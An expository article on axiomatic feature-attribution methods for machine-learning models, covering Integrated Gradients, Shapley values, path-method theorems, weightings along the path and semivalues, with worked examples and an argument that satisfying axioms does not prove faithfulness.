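# Choosing the measure in axiomatic attribution methods, and why satisfying axioms does not prove faithfulness

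## Attributions, axioms and measures

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing credit for it among the model's input features. These features might be the pixels of an image, the words of a question or the entries in a credit file, and the model's output is a number, such as the probability of one label. An attribution method takes the model and one input and returns a score for each feature. The vector of these scores is called the attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applied such a method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The scores were concentrated on a few pixels that looked like lesions, and were positive around the edge of a lesion and negative inside it. The researchers inferred that the network relied on the lesion's boundary.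 The hard part of the subject is deciding whether the scores justify that inference.

The model is a function $f$ from $\mathbb{R}^n$ to the real numbers, the input is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and the attribution is a vector $a(f, x, x') = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The argument $x'$ is the baseline, the reference input that the method compares with $x$. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by noting that people assign blame to a cause by imagining it absent and considering what would have changed. For an image network, they use an all-black image to represent absence. For a text network, they use a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no actual text. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) considers an explicit baseline an advantage because choosing one requires researchers to state the question they are asking, but warns that an average state the physical system never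 enters may be a poor choice.

Gradient times input can give a score of zero to a feature that changed the output, even in a network with one input. The method is adapted from linear models, where practitioners multiply each coefficient by the feature's value. A deep network has no such coefficients, so the natural substitute is the gradient, which lists the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes. Let $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets a score of zero, although it alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

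### The case for axioms

A wrong score that is obvious with one variable is impossible to spot with ten thousand pixels, which is why Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms. In one of their examples, they attributed the predictions of a network that classifies questions by the type of answer they call for. For a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the word "charles" came out as a trigger for "yes/no". They took this as a flaw in the model, which they thought had learned a silly correlation. That is plausible, but a bad attribution method applied to a sensible model could produce the same result.

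The two cases are hard to separate by experiment. One common test randomly alters the top-scoring pixels and measures how far the model's output falls, on the assumption that good scores identify the pixels the output depends on. But the output may fall only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Another test measures how much of the attribution lands inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. This penalises a correct attribution whenever the model also uses the surroundings, and in a photograph of a cabbage butterfly the method highlighted pixels on the leaf. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish between artefacts of the altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving method.

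So they wrote down properties that any reasonable method should have, whatever the model, and looked for a method that provably has them. They conclude that the axiomatic approach "rules out artifacts of the last type", meaning those caused by the attribution method itself. This claim is too strong, because a proof rules out only the faults that the axioms describe.

The same paper describes a case where the researchers could trace an odd attribution to the network rather than to the attribution method. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, several atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. This led the researchers to suspect that the network treated those atoms alike. They confirmed it by inspecting the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

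### Six axioms

The 2017 paper states its axioms mostly in words. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, restated them as formulas, along these lines:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. | $\sum_i a_i(f,x,x') = f(x) - f(x')$ |
| Dummy, or Sensitivity(b) | A feature on which the model never depends gets score zero. | If $\partial f/\partial x_i = 0$ everywhere, then $a_i(f,x,x') = 0$ |
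| Sensitivity(a) | If input and baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. | If $x_j = x'_j$ for all $j \neq i$ and $f(x) \neq f(x')$, then $a_i(f,x,x') \neq 0$ |
| Linearity | The attribution of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions. | $a(bf + cg, x, x') = b\,a(f,x,x') + c\,a(g,x,x')$ |
| Implementation invariance | Two models with the same outputs on all inputs get the same attribution. | If $f(z) = g(z)$ for all $z$, then $a(f,x,x') = a(g,x,x')$ |
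| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline get equal scores. | If swapping $z_i$ and $z_j$ never changes $f(z)$, and $x_i = x_j$, $x'_i = x'_j$, then $a_i = a_j$ |

Completeness puts attribution scores in the same unit as the model's output. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) explains that the size of a score is then the amount of the change in output from baseline to input that is attributed to that feature, and the sign is the direction of that contribution. This matters most where people use the output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium estimated from credit features. Linearity preserves any additive structure of the model in the scores, so doubling the output doubles every score.

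Implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. Training can end at quite different weights for the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues think an explanation should not depend on which weights training reaches. Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, break this axiom. Both pass scores backwards through the network layer by layer, using finite differences in place of derivatives. By the chain rule, derivatives combined across layers equal the derivative of the whole function, but the rule fails for finite differences, so the scores depend on how the network computes the function. However, a method that satisfies the axiom cannot distinguish two networks that reach the same outputs by different internal routes.

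Completeness implies Sensitivity(a) for some attribution methods but not all. Completeness fixes only the total of the attributions, so a rule that always assigns the entire difference in output to feature 1 is complete, even though it gives feature 2 nothing when only feature 2 has changed. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that completeness implies Sensitivity(a), reasoning that if only one feature changed, the whole difference must go to it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) repeat the implication in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Lundstrom and colleagues correct this by noting that the implication holds for Integrated Gradients and its close relatives, because those methods give zero to any feature that has not changed, but not for attribution methods in general.

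### Integrated Gradients, worked on a small function

Integrated Gradients (IG) is the method that Sundararajan and colleagues arrived at. Instead of taking the gradient at the input alone, it walks along the straight line from baseline to input, averages the gradient on the way, and multiplies by the change in each feature:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

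Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. On the flat-topped function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average gradient is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so the score is 1, which matches the change in the function's output. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral.

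The proofs that IG satisfies the axioms are short. The formula depends on the model only through its gradient, which is the same for any two networks that compute the same function, so implementation invariance holds. Linearity holds because derivatives and integrals are linear. If the model never depends on a feature, the derivative for that feature is zero, and so is its score. Completeness holds because the scores sum to the integral of the rate at which $f$ changes along the line, which is $f(x) - f(x')$ by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Symmetric features with matching values have equal derivatives all along the line, so they get equal scores. A drawback is that the factor $x_i - x'_i$ gives zero to every feature at its baseline value, so with a black baseline the black pixels of a blackbird always score zero, as Lundstrom and colleagues note.

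Now take a function small enough to check by hand:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2^2, \qquad x = (1, 1), \qquad x' = (0, 0)$$

The output goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The partial derivatives are $x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_2$, and on the straight line both features equal $\alpha$, so the derivatives there are $\alpha^2$ and $2\alpha^2$. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

$$\mathrm{IG} = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

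which sums to 1, as completeness requires. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the pattern is general. When the model is a product of powers, each measured from the baseline, IG shares out the output in proportion to the exponents.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff, gives a different answer. It switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over all the orders. In this function the output changes only at the second switch, whichever feature comes second, so each feature gets ½. These attributions also sum to 1, and the Shapley value also satisfies all six axioms.

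Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive for functions like this one. Their example multiplies two features raised to the powers 100 and 1. IG gives the first feature 100/101 of the credit, while the Shapley value gives it half, and their objection is easy to understand in that case. But setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, so someone who wants to know which features are necessary for the output might reasonably prefer the equal split. The 2017 paper compares the two methods on another function, the minimum of two numbers, and acknowledges that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

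### What a measure is

Each of these answers depends on a choice of weights. A measure assigns weight to sets of objects, which in attribution may be points in the input space, paths from baseline to input, or baselines. Two simple cases matter most here. A Dirac measure puts all its weight on one point, so integrating a function against it gives the function's value at that point. The Lebesgue measure spreads weight evenly, so that a stretch of line gets weight equal to its length, and integrating a function against it over the interval from 0 to 1 gives the function's ordinary average.

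For the example function, putting all the weight at the end of the line, $\alpha = 1$, gives scores of $(1, 2)$. This is gradient times input again, and the scores sum to 3 even though the output rose by only 1. Putting all the weight at the midpoint gives $(\tfrac14, \tfrac12)$, which sums to only $\tfrac34$. Spreading the weight evenly along the whole line gives IG's scores of $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$, which sum to 1.

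Other weightings lie between these. *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (2025) inserts a weight function $g(\alpha)$ into the IG integral. This keeps implementation invariance, the dummy axiom and symmetry, but loses completeness unless $g$ equals 1 throughout. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) gives a condition for completeness on a single model, which is that $g$ must equal 1 wherever the output is changing. This is stricter than necessary. With $g(\alpha) = \tfrac43\alpha$, the example function still gets $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$, because the excess weight near the input cancels the shortfall near the baseline. Only even weight is complete for every model, and in that sense completeness fixes the weights along the line. It does not justify using a straight path or starting it at $(0,0)$.

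If the path starts at $(1, 0)$ instead, where the output is also 0, only the second feature changes, and IG gives $(0, 1)$. A user who cannot choose between the two baselines can average their attributions, which with equal weights gives $(\tfrac16, \tfrac56)$. Expected gradients, a variant of IG, averages over a collection of baselines with equal weights. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) argues that some baselines are more relevant to a given input than others, and weights them unequally.

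Methods that integrate also differ in what they weight. IG weights gradients, while Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, weight the model's outputs. Their score for feature $j$ is $\int f(y)\,d\mu_j(y)$, where $\mu_j$ is a measure on the input space specific to that feature. The measure may be signed, so some regions can have negative weight. Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, expresses both IG and the Shapley value as weighted integrals of contributions, with weights on points of the line in IG and on subsets of features in the Shapley value. This shared form makes the methods easier to compare, but it does not determine which weights to use.

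*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) makes that problem explicit. It divides each small change in the output among the features according to a weighting function, notes that weights proportional to the gradient give roughly IG and weights proportional to its square give another published method, and asks which weighting is optimal. On the example function, along the same straight line, the squared version gives $(\tfrac15, \tfrac45)$, which also satisfies completeness, though the method violates linearity. The six axioms do not supply a standard for "optimal" that would decide even between IG and the Shapley value. Someone therefore has to choose the measure, and it matters who chooses and on what grounds.

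The proof that IG is complete holds for any reasonably smooth function, so it applies equally to a carefully trained network and one with random weights. What can we learn from such a proof about a particular model, and what more would we need to show before calling the scores faithful, meaning that they accurately describe how that model behaves?

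## How paths are weighted, and what the axioms leave open

Proving that an attribution method satisfies linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom shows that it belongs to a family of methods, whose members can give completely different attributions for the same model. The description of this family comes from economics, where the problem was to divide the cost of a shared service among its users. Each user's demand corresponds to a feature, the total cost to the model's output, and the users' bills to the attributions.

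### Friedman's theorem

The family consists of path methods and averages of path methods. Take any curve $\gamma(t)$ that leads from the baseline at $t=0$ to the input at $t=1$. The path method for that curve gives feature $i$ the score

$$A_i^\gamma(f,x,x') = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

which adds up the changes in output that come from feature $i$ moving. IG uses the straight line. The Shapley value averages over $n!$ paths, one for each order of switching the features. All of these paths are monotone, meaning that no feature ever moves back towards its baseline value.

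Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved for cost sharing that the three axioms allow exactly the weighted mixtures of monotone path methods:

$$A(f,x,x') = \int A^\gamma(f,x,x')\,d\mu(\gamma)$$

Here $\mu$ is a probability measure on the monotone paths from $x'$ to $x$. A method satisfies the axioms if and only if it is such a mixture. The measure may depend on the input and the baseline, but not on the model, so a method that chooses its path using the model's gradients generally violates linearity.

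Each score involves only one partial derivative because of the dummy and linearity axioms. Suppose two models have the same partial derivative for feature $i$ everywhere. Their difference does not depend on feature $i$, so the dummy axiom gives feature $i$ a score of zero for the difference, and linearity then makes its scores in the two models equal. Lundstrom and colleagues state as a lemma that a feature's score can depend only on the input, the baseline and that feature's own partial derivative. The measure $\mu$ specifies where in the input space to read the derivative and how much each place counts.

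### The repair for neural networks

Friedman's theorem covers smooth cost functions that start at zero and never fall when a demand rises, and it assumes that nobody receives a negative bill. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to neural networks, arguing that the two problems match once the baseline is zero. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the problems differ, because a network's output can fall as a feature rises. An attribution method for networks therefore has to allow negative scores, which also allows paths that double back.

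In the running example, $f = x_1x_2^2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, suppose the path goes once around the unit square before heading for the input. It raises $x_2$ to 1, raises $x_1$ to 1, lowers $x_2$ to 0 and lowers $x_1$ to 0. The output rises by 1 while $x_1$ moves and falls by 1 while $x_2$ moves, so the lap contributes $(1,-1)$. The path then raises $x_2$ followed by $x_1$, which contributes $(1,0)$, for a total of $(2,-1)$. This method satisfies linearity, completeness, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance, yet it gives $x_2$ a negative score even though raising $x_2$ never lowers the output on this square. Each additional lap moves another unit of credit from $x_2$ to $x_1$, so the scores are unbounded.

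Lundstrom and colleagues add a condition called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls along any monotone path from baseline to input. This carries over to networks what the economists had assumed about bills, and with it the theorem holds for smooth models. A smooth model on a bounded box has bounded slopes, so adding a steep enough linear function makes it non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum, and we can subtract the linear function again because attribution is linear.

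Networks with ReLU or max units are not smooth, but the result extends to them as long as almost none of the paths run along a crease. This condition can fail even for a function as simple as $\max(x_1,x_2)$. The straight line from baseline $(0,0)$ to input $(1,1)$ lies entirely on the crease, where the partial derivatives do not exist, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that the path integral is therefore undefined. When the line meets the creases only in a set of length zero, they prove that replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation gives IG scores that converge to those of the original network as the smoothing is reduced.

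In 2022 it was still unknown which methods satisfy the axioms when non-decreasing positivity is not required. Lundstrom and colleagues conjecture that these are the mixtures of paths that may double back but have bounded length. They also found the same gap in two later uniqueness proofs, which had borrowed from the cost-sharing literature in the same way.

### How much freedom remains

Even with the repair in place, the axioms leave the example wide open. Change $x_1$ first and nothing happens, because $x_2$ is still zero. The whole rise comes when $x_2$ moves, and the scores are $(0,1)$. Change $x_2$ first and they are $(1,0)$. A mixture that puts weight $p$ on the path that changes $x_1$ first gives

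$$(1-p,\; p)$$

and every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 satisfies linearity, completeness and the dummy axiom, with non-decreasing positivity thrown in. Setting $p=\tfrac12$ gives the Shapley value. Setting $p=\tfrac23$ reproduces the IG scores on this model, but only on this model: for $x_1^2x_2$ the same mixture still gives $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$, whereas IG gives $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13)$.

The freedom comes entirely from interactions between features. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, the three axioms fix every score, because each feature must get the change in its own term. With two features, Green's theorem shows that the scores of $x_1$ along two monotone paths differ by the integral of $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ over the region between them. In the example, this mixed derivative is $2x_2$. Its integral over the whole unit square is 1, which equals the total credit.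 Its integral over the triangle below the diagonal is $\tfrac13$, which is the difference between the IG score of $x_1$ and its score of 0 when it changes first.

Adding the symmetry axiom narrows the range considerably at this input. The features of $x_1x_2^2$ are not interchangeable, but $\mu$ cannot depend on the model, so symmetry on other models still constrains it. The sum $x_1x_2^2 + x_1^2x_2$ is symmetric and rises by 2, so each feature must get 1 from it. Combining this with the area formula gives $x_1$ a score in the original model of

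$$\tfrac12 + \int\!\left(\iint_{D_\gamma} (x_2 - x_1)\,dx_1\,dx_2\right)d\mu(\gamma)$$

where $D_\gamma$ is the region below the path. The inner integral takes its lowest value, $-\tfrac16$, on the diagonal, and its highest, 0, on the two paths along the edges. So the score of $x_1$ has to lie between $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac12$, with IG at one end and the Shapley value at the other, and mixtures of the two fill the gap.

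But the symmetry axiom applies only when the two features have equal values, so it does not constrain the attributions at the input $(1,2)$, and the full range is possible again.

### Four sets of axioms that single out IG

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four ways to make IG the only method that satisfies the axioms. Each adds an axiom that a user may or may not want.

One of them assumes a single monotone path instead of a mixture, then adds symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance requires that the scores stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Symmetry alone is not enough, a point that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn credit to Lerma and Lucas. For example, the serial cost rule, whose generating path Friedman studied, raises all the features at the same speed and stops each one when it reaches its value. Features with equal values always move together,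 so the rule is symmetric. For $x_1x_2^2$ at the input $(1,2)$ it gives $(\tfrac13,\tfrac{11}{3})$. Measuring $x_2$ in units twice as large doesn't change the model, but the input becomes $(1,1)$, so both features move together the whole way and the scores become $(\tfrac43,\tfrac83)$.

Scale invariance rules this out by requiring the path for every input to be a rescaled copy of one path from $(0,\dots,0)$ to $(1,\dots,1)$. On that path, all features start at 0 and end at 1, so symmetry applies and the path has to be the diagonal.

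Scale invariance is desirable when features come in arbitrary units. The Shapley value has it too, but the assumption of a single path excludes the Shapley value here. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn motivate that assumption by computing time, since an exact Shapley value takes time exponential in the number of features. This is a good reason to use IG, but it doesn't show that IG's scores are more accurate. IG's invariance is also limited to affine changes. If we replace $x_2$ in the example by its square, $u = x_2^2$, the model becomes $x_1u$, and IG gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ instead of $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$. The Shapley value stays the same, because it uses only the model's outputs at points where each feature takes its baseline or input value. This is an advantage for a feature such as income, which analysts record sometimes in dollars and sometimes as a logarithm.

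Proportionality leads to IG without assuming a path. The axiom requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. IG is the only method that satisfies it together with linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity and scale invariance. For example, $f=(x_1+x_2)^3$ has an output of 27 at $(1,2)$. IG gives $(9,18)$, in proportion to the features, while the Shapley value gives $(10,17)$. If the features are two people's contributions to a common fund, the proportional split is hard to dispute, because each dollar has the same value whoever paid it. But an image classifier whose output depends only on the sum of its pixels is hard to find, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

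Symmetric monotonicity applies when one model is nowhere more sensitive to feature $i$ than another model is to feature $j$. It requires that the score of $i$ in the first model, divided by the change in $i$ from its baseline, not exceed the same ratio for $j$ in the second. A feature at its baseline value gets zero. Together with completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, this again leaves only IG for smooth models. In the cubic example, the two partial derivatives of $(x_1+x_2)^3$ are equal everywhere, so the two features must get the same score per unit. IG gives 9 and 9, while the Shapley value gives 10 and 8.5. This guarantee is useful to a lender who compares the score per dollar of income with the score per dollar of savings, or who compares two versions of a scoring model. It is only meaningful if the units of different features are comparable.

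The last route takes as an axiom IG's rule of dividing a product of powers among its variables in proportion to their exponents. A continuity condition extends this rule to any model with a convergent Taylor series by requiring the scores of the Taylor approximations to converge to the scores of the model. The rule suits users who think a factor that appears twice in a product should get twice the credit, but not those who think of $x_2^2$ as a single quantity, such as the area of a square plot.

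Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that no cost-sharing method can satisfy every desirable property, and they do not claim to have found the one right method. They see their more specific axioms as describing the contexts in which IG is preferable.

### Rotating the axes

Another argument for the straight line comes from using IG inside a network, where researchers attribute the activity of one layer to the layer before it. The state of a hidden layer is a vector, and any set of perpendicular axes describes it equally well. We can therefore rotate the axes so that one of them points from the baseline to the input. The baseline and the input then differ only along that axis, so a sensible attribution should give the other axes no credit. Supposedly, only the straight line achieves this for every model.

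Whether that follows depends on what happens to the paths when the axes are rotated. If the user reruns the method in the new axes, the requirement does not exclude any mixture in Friedman's family, including the Shapley value. The input and baseline now differ in only one coordinate, and a monotone path cannot change the others, so every mixture gives that coordinate all the credit. The argument needs the stronger premise that the same curves keep the same weights whichever axes the user picks. With that premise, the proof takes one line, because only the straight path is monotone in the rotated axes.

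A longer proof from the same premise looks for a model on which a curved path gives itself away. Let $s$ be the distance travelled in the direction of the line, and let $r_k$ be the displacement in the $k$-th perpendicular direction. The candidate model is $s\,e^{-c|r|^2}$, with the claim that no monotone path gives any perpendicular direction a negative score, so that positive scores in a mixture cannot cancel. With two features the claim is true. With three it is false. Go from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$ by changing the features in order, set $c=10$, and the direction that separates the first feature from the second gets a negative score. The polynomial $-s|r|^2$ repairs the proof. Integration by parts gives the $k$-th perpendicular direction a score of

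$$\int r_k^2\,ds$$

and $s$ never decreases along a monotone path, so this is never negative, and it is positive for some $k$ unless the path is straight.

The mathematics can be made to work, but the premise that the axes are arbitrary is weak. Input features such as age and blood pressure already define meaningful axes, and a user has no reason to care how the method treats a blend of the two. Even in a hidden layer, the axes are not always arbitrary, since applying ReLU to each unit separately singles out the units' axes.

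### Weights along the straight line

After choosing the straight-line path, one must still decide how much each point on it should count. *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* gives several reasons for weighting the points unevenly. More weight near the input emphasises the last stage of the prediction, while more weight near the baseline emphasises its beginnings. Low weight in between reduces the influence of unrealistic blends of the two, on which the model may behave erratically.

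The cost of uneven weights is easy to derive. Write $F(\alpha)$ for the output at the point $x' + \alpha(x-x')$. By the chain rule, $F'(\alpha)$ is the sum over features of $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ at that point. With weight $g(\alpha)$, the scores therefore add up to $\int_0^1 g(\alpha)F'(\alpha)\,d\alpha$, while completeness demands $\int_0^1 F'(\alpha)\,d\alpha$. The gap is

$$R(g) = \int_0^1 \bigl(1-g(\alpha)\bigr)F'(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

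The gap can be zero for a single model by coincidence. If it is zero for every model, it must be zero for a model whose output changes at the rate $F'(\alpha) = 1-g(\alpha)$. The gap for that model is the integral of $(1-g)^2$, which is zero only if $g$ equals 1 almost everywhere.

The models $x_1x_2^2$ and $x_1+x_2$ are enough to show what different weights do. From the baseline $(0,0)$ to the input $(1,1)$, the output rises by 1 for the first model and by 2 for the second.

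| Weight on the line | Total weight | Scores for $x_1x_2^2$ | Scores for $x_1+x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g = 1$ (IG) | 1 | $(\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ | $(1,1)$ |
| $g = \alpha$ | $\tfrac12$ | $(\tfrac14,\tfrac12)$ | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ |
| $g = 2\alpha$ | 1 | $(\tfrac12,1)$ | $(1,1)$ |
| $g = e^{\alpha}$ | 1.72 | $(0.72, 1.44)$ | $(1.72,1.72)$ |
| All weight at the input | 1 | $(1,2)$ | $(1,1)$ |

The dementia paper used the weight $e^\alpha$ on brain scans. This weight inflates the scores of every linear model by 72%, but the researchers normalised their maps afterwards, which removed the absolute scale. On the linear model, any weighting with a total of 1 gives the right answer. On $x_1x_2^2$, the ratio between the two scores is 1 to 2 in every row because both derivatives grow as $\alpha^2$ along the line, so the weighting changes the size of the scores but not their ranking. In other models,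 the weighting can change the ranking, because shifting weight towards the input lowers the score of a feature whose effect saturates early relative to one whose effect comes late.

### Prices and semivalues

Economists had already worked out what happens when the adding-up axiom is dropped. In *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, Samet and Tauman (1982) considered a producer who makes several goods and wants a price for each. They required the prices to have four properties. Prices should not depend on the units of measurement. Goods that play the same part in the cost function, like red cars and blue cars, should have the same price. If the cost splits into labour and materials, the prices should split the same way. And if making more never lowers the cost, no price should be negative.

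The price rules with these properties are exactly

$$P_i(F,a) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(ta)\,d\mu(t)$$

where $F$ is the cost function, $a$ is the vector of quantities and $\mu$ is a non-negative measure on $[0,1]$. Multiplying each price by its quantity turns prices into attributions with a zero baseline. Samet and Tauman suggest picturing a producer who builds up the whole order in fixed proportions, charges each small step at its current marginal cost, and then averages those charges with the weights in $\mu$.

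The proof shows why the path is a straight line. With one good, the price is a positive linear function of the marginal cost curve, so Riesz's representation theorem lets it be represented by a measure. With several goods, the proof starts with a cost that is a power of a weighted sum, $(n_1x_1 + \dots + n_mx_m)^l$. The axioms on units and on identical goods reduce this to the case of one good, so the same measure applies along the line from zero to $a$. Such powers generate all polynomials, and polynomials approximate every smooth cost function. The axiom on identical goods, such as red and blue cars, therefore keeps the rule on the diagonal, as proportionality does for IG.

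Adding the requirement that revenue equal cost forces $\mu$ to be the Lebesgue measure, which gives the Aumann–Shapley prices, the economists' version of IG. Cornell University used these prices to bill its internal telephone calls. Samet and Tauman also show that if one instead strengthens the positivity axiom to require non-negative prices whenever the cost is non-decreasing, even if only in a neighbourhood of $a$, all the weight goes to the endpoint and the prices are marginal costs up to a constant factor.

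No weighting can satisfy both completeness and the stronger positivity axiom. Under that axiom, a cost function that is flat near $a$ must get a price of zero, because both the function and its negative are non-decreasing there. For example, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ is flat around $x=2$, so its score there must be zero, but completeness requires a score of 1. Zero is the right score for someone who wants to know what a small change to the input would do, and 1 is right for someone who wants to account for the difference from the baseline.

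Game theory has a parallel result for methods that switch features fully on or off. In *Value Theory without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) removed completeness, which game theorists call efficiency, from the axioms of the Shapley value. They reasoned that efficiency is natural for dividing a payoff fairly, but not for describing the prospects of playing a given role in the game. Their remaining axioms are linearity, symmetry, monotonicity (if adding players never lowers the payoff, no player's value is negative) and projection (in an additive game, each player gets exactly the amount that player adds). They call a rule that satisfies these axioms a semivalue.

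For finite games the semivalues correspond one to one with the probability measures on $[0,1]$. Player $i$'s score is the expected change when $i$ joins a group that includes each other player independently with probability $t$, where $t$ is drawn from the measure. The uniform measure gives the Shapley value, the only semivalue that is efficient for all games. In the running example a feature matters only if the other is already switched on, so each feature's score is the average of $t$. Putting all the weight at $t=1$ gives $(1,1)$, the result of removing each feature separately from the full input, and putting it all at $t=0$ gives $(0,0)$, the result of adding each feature separately to the baseline.

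For games with a continuum of players, Dubey and colleagues find that semivalues are weighted averages along the diagonal, with a bounded, non-negative weight function that integrates to 1. This excludes putting all the weight at one point. The games they consider need derivatives only at almost every $t$, so the derivative at a chosen point may not exist. The same problem arises when taking the gradient of a ReLU network at an input that lies on a crease.

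The projection axiom is a useful minimum condition on a weighting along the line. It requires a total weight of 1, which rules out the weight $g=\alpha$. It also guarantees that a linear model's attributions are its coefficients times the feature changes, which is the one case where everybody agrees on the answer.

### Sampling baselines along the line

That failure matters for *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, a variant of IG that arrives at the weight $g=\alpha$ from a different starting point. A user who distrusts a single baseline might draw many baselines from the line between the original baseline and the input, compute IG from each, and average. The paper proves that this is the same as weighting the line. IG from a baseline at position $s$ integrates the gradient from $s$ to 1, so the point $\alpha$ contributes only when $s\le\alpha$. If the user draws $s$ from a density $p$, this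 happens with probability

$$G(\alpha) = \int_0^\alpha p(s)\,ds$$

so the average equals a single weighted integral with $g=G$. Uniform sampling gives $g=\alpha$. The weights that arise this way are exactly those that climb from 0 to 1 without falling, so neither even weights nor $e^\alpha$ are among them.

The equivalence saves computation. Averaging over $m$ randomly sampled baselines requires a path integral for each one, and the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$. The weighted integral takes no more computation than ordinary IG, and for smooth models its error shrinks like $1/m$. The scores also satisfy a modified form of completeness, because they add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the sampled baselines. In the running example, the output at position $s$ is $s^3$, which averages $\tfrac14$, and the scores $(\tfrac14,\tfrac12)$ sum to $1-\tfrac14=\tfrac34$.

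The paper's other main claim is that the method is more stable, with a third of the variance of IG under uniform sampling. This is much weaker than it sounds. The derivation treats the gradient along the line as a signal plus white noise, which makes the variance of a score proportional to $\int g^2$. That is 1 for IG and $\tfrac13$ for $g=\alpha$, and simulations on three small functions gave ratios between 0.334 and 0.339. But the weight also shrinks the scores. On a linear model they come out at half their proper size, and doubling them to correct this multiplies the variance by 4. The result is

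$$4\times\tfrac13 = \tfrac43$$

of the variance of IG. In the simulation on the linear function $x_1+x_2+x_3$, the reported variances were 0.00992 for IG and 0.00333 for the new method. After the correction the second figure is 0.0133. Multiplying every IG score by 0.58 would also cut its variance to a third, and nobody would call the result more stable.

For linear models, no other sampling density improves on IG's variance. After rescaling to a total weight of 1, the variance relative to IG is $\int g^2 / (\int g)^2$, which is at least 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with equality only for constant weights. For other models, the comparison depends on where along the line the output changes. On $x_1x_2^2$, the gradients are largest near the input, so the weight $\alpha$ reduces the scores only to three quarters of their IG values, and the variance relative to the squared score falls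 to 0.59 of its value under IG. On the flat-topped function with baseline 0 and input 2, all the change happens in the first half of the line, so the score drops from 1 to $\tfrac14$ and the relative variance is 5.3 times that of IG. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the integral to handle this kind of saturation.

Under the white-noise assumption, the weight with the best signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the true gradient along the line. That weight differs across models and features, so a method that used it would no longer be linear.

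## Attribution as a weighted sum of the model's outputs

Path methods weight the model's gradients, whereas Taimeskhanov and Garreau weight its outputs. They start with a kind of model so simple that its attribution should be uncontroversial, and build every other model out of it. Path methods are instead justified by stating axioms for every model and finding which methods satisfy them. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep the linearity axiom but drop completeness and the dummy axiom, which they find too restrictive.

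### Building a model from boxes

The simple model outputs 1 when the input lies inside a certain box and 0 otherwise. With two features between 0 and 1, the box might be $a < x_1 \le b$ and $c < x_2 \le d$. Taimeskhanov and Garreau first consider giving a feature a score of 1 if its value lies within the box's limits for that feature, and 0 if not. They then multiply each score by the length of the box's other side, so feature 1 gets $d-c$ instead of 1, and feature 2 gets $b-a$. They reason that if the box spans almost the whole range of $x_2$, the output depends mostly on $x_1$, so feature 1 should get most of the credit.

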